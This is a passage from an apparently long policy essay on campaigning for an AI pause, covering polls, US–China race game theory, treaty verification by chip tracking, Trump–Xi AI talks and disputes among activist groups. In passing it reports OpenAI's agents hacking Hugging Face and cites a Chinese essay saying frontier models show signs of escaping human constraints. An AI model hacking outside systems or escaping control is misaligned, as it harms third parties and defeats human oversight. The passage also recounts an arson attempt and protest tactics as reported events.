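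What politicians do after hearing the argument is the best evidence of which obstacle is most common. In Britain, ControlAI's results suggest that ignorance was the main obstacle for ordinary members of both houses. Ministers have heard the argument too, so ignorance doesn't explain why they refuse to act on it. They may disbelieve it or expect that acting on it would do them too much harm. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because a minister who privately agrees has good reason to sound sceptical. Confidential interviews with retired ministers and their advisers would be a cheap way to find out. Until someone does that, campaigners can expect briefings to work well on ordinary members, who have less power than ministers.

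American legislators might gain politically by acting on AI, because voters don't clearly trust either party more on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better. A politician who became known for controlling AI would have few rivals. But if one party takes up the cause first, the other may reject it, and there is some sign of this already. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Some of the change could come from comparing different pollsters, but by September Trump had come out against slowing AI down and Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban.

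### Extinction, jobs or electricity bills

PauseAI sometimes starts a conversation with jobs, ControlAI with extinction, and the groups that won local votes in November talked mostly about data centres. The usual argument for starting with jobs or electricity bills is that people find them more real. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Politico poll, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, and 21% said job losses.

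However, loss of control is a common concern. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control and on workers, but Democrats cared more about environmental harm and Republicans more about the economy and foreign competition. A campaign that leads with the environmental damage from data centres therefore divides the parties, and a binding American law would need votes from both.

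"Human control" is also easier to accept than "extinction". A voter can want people to stay in charge of AI without believing that it will kill everyone. But "human control" is vague enough for almost any politician to endorse, so campaigners would have to attach a specific demand to it.

Each worry about AI has its own remedy, so a campaign choosing an argument has more to consider than how popular it is. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that competing interpretations of AI can turn into coalitions and policy demands. If so, the argument that brings people into a campaign also affects which policies they will accept.

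| What worries voters | What a legislature could offer them | Likely effect on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity bills | Make AI companies pay for their own power supply | Small; new data centres might become easier to approve |
| Lost jobs | Retraining, benefits, or a human driver in every truck | Small; companies could still train more capable models |
| Children and chatbots | Age limits and liability for harm | Small |
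| Corporate power | Break up or restrain the largest companies | Uncertain; more companies might join the race |
| Loss of control | Compulsory testing, licensing or a pause | Large if the rules are strict |

Theusch imagines self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway. A law requiring human drivers would give him what he most wants, so he would have little reason to keep campaigning, and OpenAI could still train its next model as planned. But he also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it, so a campaigner who talked to him only about trucks would underestimate him.

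Jobs and electricity bills are still useful for bringing in people who would never come to a meeting about superintelligence, and unions and residents' groups have members and money that AI safety groups lack. But a government under pressure from a broad coalition will look for the smallest concession that splits it, and cheaper electricity costs an AI company far less than a pause. Settling the demand in advance isn't enough to prevent this. PauseAI did so before its London march, and Pull The Plug still left a pause out of its next march. Before sharing a campaign, a group that wants a pause should ask its partners whether they would turn down a deal that gave them everything they wanted but did not restrict frontier AI, because most would probably take it.

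## What would persuade Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a lasting pause needs the consent of both governments. Neither has given it. The usual American reason, which Donald Trump gave the UN in September 2026, is that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

### The argument for racing

There is a serious argument behind Trump's slogan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject it, trace it to four assumptions:

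- Companies can soon build AI that matches the best human experts in every field.
- Whoever controls such AI first can dominate everyone else.
- A country's security therefore depends on who gets it first.
- The other side is racing already or soon will be.

If all four are true, an American president who stops alone barely reduces the danger, because a Chinese system could still escape human control. He also risks leaving his country vulnerable to an authoritarian rival. Shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this plan to argue that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage. Officials in Beijing can make the same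 argument against a halt by China alone, and American limits on chip exports give them reason to think that Washington wants a permanent lead.

The second assumption is the easiest to attack. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a nuclear power, and a large lead is hard to keep. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally rate AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. But a president could want the lead just for better cyberweapons, without expecting total domination.

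### When racing is rational

In Roussel and colleagues' model, C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning safely counts as 1. Their formulas give a state these payoffs if racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the state and its rival are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that someone can build superintelligence.

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
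| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Best choice | Race, whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At C = 1, both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each gains by breaking the pause. The gain is only 0.07, so a modest but certain penalty would remove the temptation to cheat. At C = 5, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. The best choice changes at about C = 1.6 and again at about C = 8.9.

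Between those two values, a state's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. Pausing is better if that chance is above 20% at C = 5, or above 79% at C = 2. A government that is terrified of losing control could therefore accept a treaty with fairly poor inspections, while one that is only worried would want nearly perfect ones. Campaigners can make a treaty more likely by convincing leaders of the danger or by paying for better inspection methods.

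They can also argue that winning would be worth less than leaders think. If the loser got 30% of the benefit instead of nothing, the first change would come at about C = 0.8, and a joint pause would be stable even at C = 1.

A state that is far behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning if both states pause. Racing while the other paused would raise that to 19%, so it won't join a pause unless C is above 3.9, compared with 1.6 when the two states are evenly matched.

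Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simpler, invented scores. In the usual argument for racing, each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer scores 4 and the state left behind scores 0. They lower the score for both racing to 1 because a joint race is dangerous, and the lone racer's score to 3 because winning may not bring domination. Racing is then no longer always the better choice. But a lone racer now scores the same as it would if neither side raced, so a government that thinks winning is worth slightly more will again be tempted to race.

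They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that scenario unrealistic. In 2025 they thought no race had begun, because they saw little government investment in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. Trump's speech makes that view harder to defend.

The model of Roussel and colleagues could fail in other ways. They assume that a pause removes all the danger and that somebody still wins safely afterwards. That fits a pause until AI is safe, but not a permanent ban, under which nobody wins. They also treat each country as a single player making a single choice. A president may care more about the next election than about a disaster under his successor, which makes a pause harder to agree on. But governments can resume development if they catch the other side cheating, so a pause is less risky than in the model.

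### What each government would need

| Need | Washington | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that the danger falls on itself | Fear of losing control of an American system, and not just of a Chinese victory | Willingness to act on warnings that official publications already print |
| A way to check the other side | Evidence that no secret Chinese site is training a larger model | The same evidence about American companies and the Pentagon |
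| A lead or parity it can accept | A halt that doesn't let China catch up | A halt that doesn't keep China in second place |
| Domestic cover | Two thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and an answer for investors | A deal that doesn't look like giving in to American pressure |

Leaders who fear only losing to the other side will speed up development when they hear that superintelligence is close and immensely powerful. Campaigners who stress its power can therefore strengthen the case for racing, unless they also convince leaders that nobody would control it.

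The two governments' demands about America's lead in AI conflict directly. Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer, but more chips would help China catch up or cheat. Washington could supply them only to data centres that inspectors monitor, so that China would gain computing power by accepting inspections. A promise to share the benefits of later AI would also help, since losing the race would then do China less harm, but Beijing would have to believe it.

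### Checking the other side

MIRI's draft treaty relies on tracking chips to enforce its ban on the largest training runs (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher thinks they could track new ones from the few factories that make them. Big data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip uses about as much as a home, so 50,000 use as much as a town. Small sites are much harder to find. China could order its companies to declare their chips, but the United States would struggle to confirm that they had all obeyed. The draft therefore lets a country that suspects a secret data centre demand an inspection, as the treaty against chemical weapons does for suspected violations. It also relies on whistleblowers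 and each country's spies.

After finding the chips, inspectors would need to know what they are doing. Scher describes three methods, all at an early stage of research.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that report on themselves | Hardware in the chip records what it computes | The country under inspection has the chips and could tamper with them |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Training a large model needs constant, heavy traffic between chips, while answering users' questions does not | Better ways of training across separate sites could get round the limit |
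| Repeating a sample of the work | The owner records every job, and inspectors rerun a few to see whether the records are true | It can't catch work on chips that nobody declared, and inspectors may see secrets |

Inspectors could detect widespread cheating by checking a small sample of computing jobs. If they reran one job in a hundred at random, an owner who had falsified 300 records would have only about a 5% chance of escaping detection. The main risk is therefore a site that inspectors don't know about.

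Counting chips isn't enough if algorithms keep improving. If they improve threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hidden site with 1% of the computing power behind today's largest model could match that model in a little over four years. MIRI would therefore ban research that makes AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that some research, such as work on training a model across many scattered computers, would weaken inspections. The paper doesn't settle which research to ban. That would be one of the hardest parts to negotiate, because a few researchers working on a new idea are harder to detect than a data center that uses as much electricity as a town.

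A treaty also needs a response to cheating. Scher considers options including sanctions and destroying infrastructure. Threatening to bomb a data centre might work against a small country, but it isn't credible between two nuclear powers. If one of them cheats, the real penalty is that the other starts racing again, so inspectors would have to detect cheating before it produced a decisive lead.

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other by being ready to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but might also start a war. If companies learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, governments could stop a project only with missiles, and they could attack the wrong building.

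### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping have made three agreements about AI in 2026, and nothing either side has published about them limits AI development. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

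The second agreement came in September, when Xi visited Washington. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists, as its seventh item, a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

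Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what they would have to tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The channel could be valuable if AI agents from one country hacked a company in the other, as OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It would also give officials practice at admitting accidents to a rival, which any pause treaty would require.

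Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both men wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

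China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), mentions neither point, nor the November round of the AI dialogue promised in the September list. Its only sentence on AI says that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding would do little to slow AI in any case, since a general could approve every strike while companies went on to build superintelligence.

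At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The meeting also took place amid new friction over American chip restrictions (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Ng expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

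### What Beijing says and what it does

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It adds that no single country could cope with such risks alone.

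Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), so it was probably not one author's slip. But it may still be the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

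The *Qiushi* essay blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and for bypassing the UN, and argues that the resulting mistrust has held up joint work on military AI and risk assessment. It also stresses that developing countries want the right to develop fairly, and it doesn't call for anyone to slow down. A Chinese negotiator could use the essay to support safety talks, but could just as easily use it to reject any pause that left the chip controls in place.

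China has done much less than the essay's language might suggest. In September it published a new safety framework that names loss of control as a risk. But Zhipu, one of its leading AI companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The government has not announced any order for them to stop.

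Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but their evidence is mostly Western. It includes open letters, American polls, the British summit and President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. None of it shows what Xi believes. A Chinese limit on self-improving AI, or an offer to let foreign inspectors into a single data centre, would be far better evidence of Beijing's concern than another essay.

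### What campaigners can do from outside

Few people negotiate these agreements. Bessent pressed for the incident channel in the meetings before the September summit, and he also received Andy Jassy's warning about Fable 5 in June. To influence the next round of talks, campaigners would do better to persuade one of his advisers than fifty members of Congress, though they would need the Senate later for a treaty. They probably can't get a meeting with an adviser themselves, but former officials and generals might, and several of them signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement.

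Campaigners can also write drafts for negotiators. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 paper by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, proposed new communication channels, emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers. Washington and Beijing now have such a channel, but that isn't evidence that they got the idea from him, since governments have used hotlines since the Cold War.

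Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, so a third complete treaty would add little. A short list of AI incidents that each side must report, with a form for reporting them, might be more useful. Negotiators have apparently not settled what to report or how, and the list is small enough for them to adopt without deciding whether to pause.

Other governments can help with inspections and make a deal politically easier to sign. American inspectors would look like spies in a Chinese data centre, as would Chinese inspectors in an American one. A treaty could instead use experts from countries that both powers tolerate, perhaps Singapore or Switzerland. *Qiushi* calls for the UN to be at the centre of a deal, while Trump rejects global rules but seems willing to bargain with Xi in person. A bilateral agreement that other countries later endorsed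 at the UN might satisfy both, and Britain could prepare for this when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Third countries have less influence if the dispute is about which country leads in AI. A declaration from Finland and Norway can't assure Washington that China won't overtake it. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more competitors would make a moratorium less likely. If the United States and China stopped, other governments would need to promise not to take their place, and campaigns in smaller countries could usefully ask their own governments for that promise.

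Scientists may be best placed to persuade Beijing. Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That wording, which Chinese participants signed, is already close to a treaty clause, though Zhipu's plans suggest that the agreement hasn't changed what companies do. A donor could pay for more of these meetings and for the two sides to test inspection methods together. This would probably do more to persuade Beijing than a petition written in London.

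### Campaigning inside China

Outsiders know very little about which campaign methods work in China. PauseAI has no groups there, and the experiments on letters, briefings and protests all took place in democracies. Since 2017, foreign non-profits have had to find a Chinese sponsor and register with the police to open an office. A public foreign campaign might fail and could endanger the Chinese scientists who agree with it.

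People in China can discuss the danger of AI in public, at least in some settings. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence") (彭 and 曾, 2026) is a conversation in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. One of the speakers, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

Nicolas Miailhe, a foreigner who runs the group AI Safety Connect, went further in October. After speaking at a forum on global governance in Xiong'an, near Beijing, he gave an interview to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. In 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?"), he said that the world must slow the race. He wanted China and the United States to agree on red lines for loss of control and misuse, starting with joint monitoring of incidents, and then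 to bring in other countries.

Miailhe's interview shows that Chinese media will sometimes print a call to slow down, but he was an invited guest who praised China's approach to governing AI. A speaker who demanded that Zhipu stop training might have been less welcome. What editors print also reveals little about what advisers tell the leadership in private.

Some Chinese commentators suspect Washington's motives. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported claims in Chinese state media that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead. Western campaigners who ask Beijing for a pause will meet the same suspicion, and they can answer it better if they can point to limits their own governments have already accepted.

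## What makes a campaigning organisation credible

Officials in Beijing doubt campaigners' motives, and an American legislator may also want to know who funds them. An AI researcher may ask whether they understand the technology. A campaign needs the trust of both legislators and researchers, but what reassures one group can easily put off the other.

### Five kinds of organisation

| Form | Examples | Who listens | Who distrusts it, and why |
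| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership movement | PauseAI, PauseAI US | Elected politicians, if the members are their voters | Researchers and donors, who can't predict what members will say or do |
| Professional lobby | ControlAI | Backbench legislators and their staff | Legislators who are wary of anyone paid to persuade them |
| Expert institute | Future of Life Institute (FLI), MIRI, Center for AI Safety | Civil servants, negotiators, journalists | Politicians who see unelected specialists with rich donors |
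| Staff or professional association | Employees who signed the 2026 pacing letter | Company managers and other engineers | Campaigners who regard the staff as part of the problem |
| Disruptive protest group | Stop AI | Journalists | AI companies, and other campaigners who fear taking the blame |

The staff association barely exists yet, as so far there is only a letter. It could be valuable because campaigners against superintelligence have no victims to point to, so they need allies who will act before harm occurs. Pi and colleagues found that professional and employee groups often object to AI before it has harmed them, to defend the standards of their work.

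Employee campaigns at Google have had mixed results. In 2018 staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let it lapse. Staff later campaigned against Project Nimbus, a much larger cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google kept that contract and in 2024 fired about 50 people over protests against it. A pause would be far more expensive for an AI company than losing either contract, so staff probably couldn't force a pause on their own. They might still win smaller concessions, such as better protection for whistleblowers.

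The best model for a campaign to persuade the American and Chinese governments may be a professional association with members in both countries. American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize five years later. Its co-founder Yevgeny Chazov treated Soviet leaders, which helped the doctors get a hearing in Moscow but made some people in the West doubt their independence. A Chinese AI scientist with similar access would face the same doubts.

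### Expertise and independence

Most people with first-hand knowledge of frontier AI got it at the companies that build it. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI says many people in the industry feel trapped in a race. It says it knows this partly because its chief executive, Fournes, and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers and machine learning specialists who left that industry. But "the industry" is vague, and Fournes has worked in quantitative finance, which is not the same as building frontier models.

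Even insiders' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 can describe how the company makes decisions, but not what its newest model does. Current employees know that but usually can't discuss it without permission, and many own shares that a pause would make less valuable. A campaign therefore has to choose between people who are up to date and people who are free to speak, unless it can reach someone like Jacob Coxon in the weeks after they resign.

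ControlAI is an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That connection gave it access to technical people, but it also lets critics say that a small company is trying to hold back its larger rivals.

Many scientists avoid these complications by signing statements instead of joining organisations. When Hinton and Bengio signed FLI's 2025 statement, they knew exactly what they were endorsing. A scientist who joined PauseAI would be associated with whatever its members did next, and far fewer prominent experts have taken that risk. Stuart Russell went further than most by speaking at PauseAI's Brussels conference.

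Even protest chants can put off potential supporters. In the forum discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one critic complains about a video of protesters chanting that AI companies "suck" and that the heads of two of them are reckless. The critic found the chants juvenile and unlikely to build useful relationships, while others thought them tame. They are tame by the standards of street protest, but a researcher who has friends at those companies, or wants their cooperation, has reason to stay away from the protest.

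### Who pays

FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports many AI safety groups. He also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested early in Anthropic. Coefficient grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. The movement's reputation suffered when one of its biggest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud.

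Critics can use these links to argue that a few rich people are orchestrating the whole campaign. The same donors also fund some of the reporting on the campaigners. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder and that FLI funds its publisher.

But people with the same donors don't necessarily take the same orders, and public conflicts between these groups suggest that nobody is coordinating them. ControlAI devotes over 500 words of its published strategy to criticising Coefficient. A Stop AI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference to insult the speaker and the audience.

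It is more plausible that donors influence what campaigners are willing to say. One commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* claims that SFF refused to fund any advocacy, or anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke in which a fictional character makes one. The commenter suspects that this made PauseAI too anxious about upsetting funders. This is one person's account, but a group with a few months' money left has good reason to be careful. Donors who hold Anthropic shares also have a financial reason to prefer rules that Anthropic can accept. Anthropic went public in November, which made those shares easier to sell, so these donors may soon provide more of the money for AI safety.

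Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, shows how hard it is to become independent of effective altruism. She spent a decade as an organiser in the movement and no longer considers herself part of it, yet in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she asked its members for donations. Leaving freed her to criticise them but didn't give her another source of money.

Small donations would remove much of the suspicion about who funds campaign groups. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, so about 1,700 people paying £5 a month could cover it. That is fewer than one in ten of the tens of thousands who signed up in September 2026. Until small donations cover their costs, campaign groups could publish their large donors' names and holdings in AI companies, and refuse money from the companies. Critics would still accuse them of serving someone's interests, but journalists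 could check whether that was true.

### Clear demands and broad appeal

PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national chapters, says in its charter that it is not against technology and is not asking for a permanent stop to AI development. It wants a pause until binding international safety standards are in place. This sounds more moderate than PauseAI's 2024 proposal, which accepted that the halt would never end if the safety problem had no solution. It is also a different demand, because governments could agree on binding standards within a few years without anyone having learned to control superintelligence, and the pause would then end under the charter's wording. Opponents can still call the group extreme by quoting the 2024 proposal, and a government can cite the charter to justify offering less than that proposal demanded.

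Staying non-partisan creates a similar conflict. Endorsing the Sanders–Casar bill gives a group a very clear demand, because the bill contains both a ban on superintelligence and a conditional pause. But the bill's supporters are mostly progressives, and a treaty would need Republican votes in the Senate. A group that stays neutral keeps its access to both parties, but has to explain why it won't support a bill that contains most of what it wants. FLI got both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice to sign its 2025 statement partly by leaving out how to enforce the prohibition. A campaign could seek similarly broad support for legislation by looking for a Republican sponsor for a narrower bill, for example on recursive self-improvement, before endorsing anyone else's.

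Members give a movement credibility that experts can't, because a politician can ignore a professor more safely than several hundred voters in a marginal seat. PauseAI UK has found that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. Even at that rate, attendance would take nearly four years to grow from 1,000 to 100,000. More members also mean more people whose behaviour the organisation can't control.

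### The dispute over PauseAI US

Elmore thinks campaigners should publicly criticise people who join or help AI companies, including those who consider themselves part of the AI safety movement. She made her case in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Shapira. Shapira credited her with raising uncomfortable truths, but objected to her speculating about people's psychology.

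Around September 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. It wrote of the people it disagrees with, "We do not attack their character," and argued that campaigners would not win by vilifying the people they were trying to negotiate with.

One commenter on the announcement summarised Elmore as arguing that this is an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. An angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and public criticism also brings in donations and volunteers. Another commenter added that people often don't let themselves think something until they have heard somebody else say it.

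Her critics replied that she had alienated many potential allies. Safety researchers inside AI companies write papers that campaigners can show to politicians, and they are less likely to help a movement that threatens them. Elmore has called for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company staff, including safety researchers. One commenter took this as a call for state violence. Another answered that a criminal trial is society's alternative to violence, and that courts could apply existing laws against reckless endangerment. A third thought the idea unwise even if it was just, because opponents fight hardest when they cannot retreat.

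Elmore's critics have the better argument about safety researchers. Campaigners need employees of AI companies to leave, report dangers or argue with their managers, and the threat of prosecution for having worked there gives those employees a reason to keep quiet. An amnesty for anyone who came forward would fit the campaign's aims better.

But PauseAI's rule is also too strict, as even some people who wanted it to cut ties with PauseAI US pointed out. Voters and legislators have to judge whether a company's leaders keep their promises, which is a question about character. One commenter suggested that organisations stick to facts anyone can check, such as the safety commitments Anthropic has weakened, and leave judgements about motives to individuals. PauseAI could adopt this approach without giving up anything it needs.

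Elmore's defenders also appealed to the radical flank effect. But the experiments on it tested disruptive tactics and extreme demands, not harsh personal criticism. The public can also hardly tell Elmore's group and PauseAI apart when they share a name. One commenter proposed that donors help Elmore start a new group with a more combative name if she gave up the PauseAI brand. Others thought PauseAI should change its name, since it can do that without her agreement.

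Elmore's public criticism is only part of what PauseAI US does. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an attendee's account of the organisation's Washington conference, which included lobbying training and meetings with politicians' offices. The attendee was pleasantly surprised by how reasonable the organisation's strategy and message were. A congressional aide who meets PauseAI US volunteers may get the same impression, but may then look up Elmore, the organisation's leader, and find the public criticism.

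### Blockades and hunger strikes

Elmore does rule out breaking the law. Stop AI's two founders had been involved in PauseAI, and she told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience.

Stop AI's campaign against OpenAI did a lot of harm to the small group in return for a few days of headlines. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Later that year a member of the protesters' legal defence team walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena, which made national news. No company is known to have changed its plans in response. One founder, Guido Reichstadter, went to jail that December for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. Stop AI says it had removed both founders by the end of the year.

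A hunger strike is less likely to antagonise people because the striker bears the harm. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in 2025, and another activist fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. He was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) reported on the strike in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

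Callender's main demand, that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement, is clear and close to what Anthony Aguirre of FLI wants. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists several others: that Anthropic stop training AI altogether, put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on its products, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Eighty percent of the $81 billion from its share offering alone would be about $65 billion, or 900 times what AI groups spent on the midterms by Gage's count. No company would agree to that, so the extra demands make it easier for Anthropic to ignore the reasonable one.

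On the eighth day of the strike, Dario Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run. Callender probably deserves little of the credit, because Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September and a large company is unlikely to plan such a delay in a week. Hunger strikes are also dangerous, and an organisation that encouraged one would share responsibility for any serious harm to the striker.

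Four days before Callender began, protesters gathered outside the same building on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut. Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that AI researchers were among them. Their main demand was a halt to recursive self-improvement, by law or voluntarily. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) accused Anthropic of extreme recklessness, but also credited Amodei with real convictions and acknowledged how hard its staff work on safety. He asked the staff to spend their time arguing with their managers or lobbying politicians for a law. An Anthropic engineer is more likely to finish reading that than a message calling everyone at the company evil, and it is no less critical of what the company does.

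Pho points out that campaigners say the danger is urgent, yet most of them are reluctant to take drastic measures. They may still believe their own warnings, though some people conclude otherwise, because someone who really expects a catastrophe should choose whatever is most likely to prevent it. Breaking the law makes sense only if it works better than lawful methods such as meeting a senator, and so far Stop AI has little evidence that it does.

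### Distancing from violence

In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. The 20-year-old suspect also allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including one saying it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him it would, and he stopped posting. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI all condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

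In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its offices because of alleged threats from a person linked to Stop AI. The group said that a senior member had renounced non-violence and that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies about him. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling for people to burn data centres.

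Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame such attacks on the groups' existence. He noted that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive, as AI companies often do, can also make people desperate.

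Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't apply only to protest groups. Altman himself once said that AI could mean "lights out for all of us", so someone who attacked him out of fear of AI could have got that fear from him. There have also been too few incidents to show whether the groups make violence more or less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, believes that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". That could be true of some people while the warnings push others towards violence.

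Campaigners can't settle this question, but they can control how they respond. The Center for AI Safety quickly parted with its new director of public engagement in 2025 after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to foster violence. Stop AI's warning about its own member is better evidence of commitment to nonviolence than either of these, because the group must have known how bad it would look. Most people never see such details, though, and after the attack on Altman, *Fortune* put PauseAI and Stop AI in the same headline.

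### One organisation or several

No single organisation could persuade everyone whose support a pause depends on. These people want different things from a campaign group, and a group that tried to satisfy all of them would often have to contradict itself.

| Whom to persuade | Most suitable organisation | What it needs most |
| --- | --- | --- |
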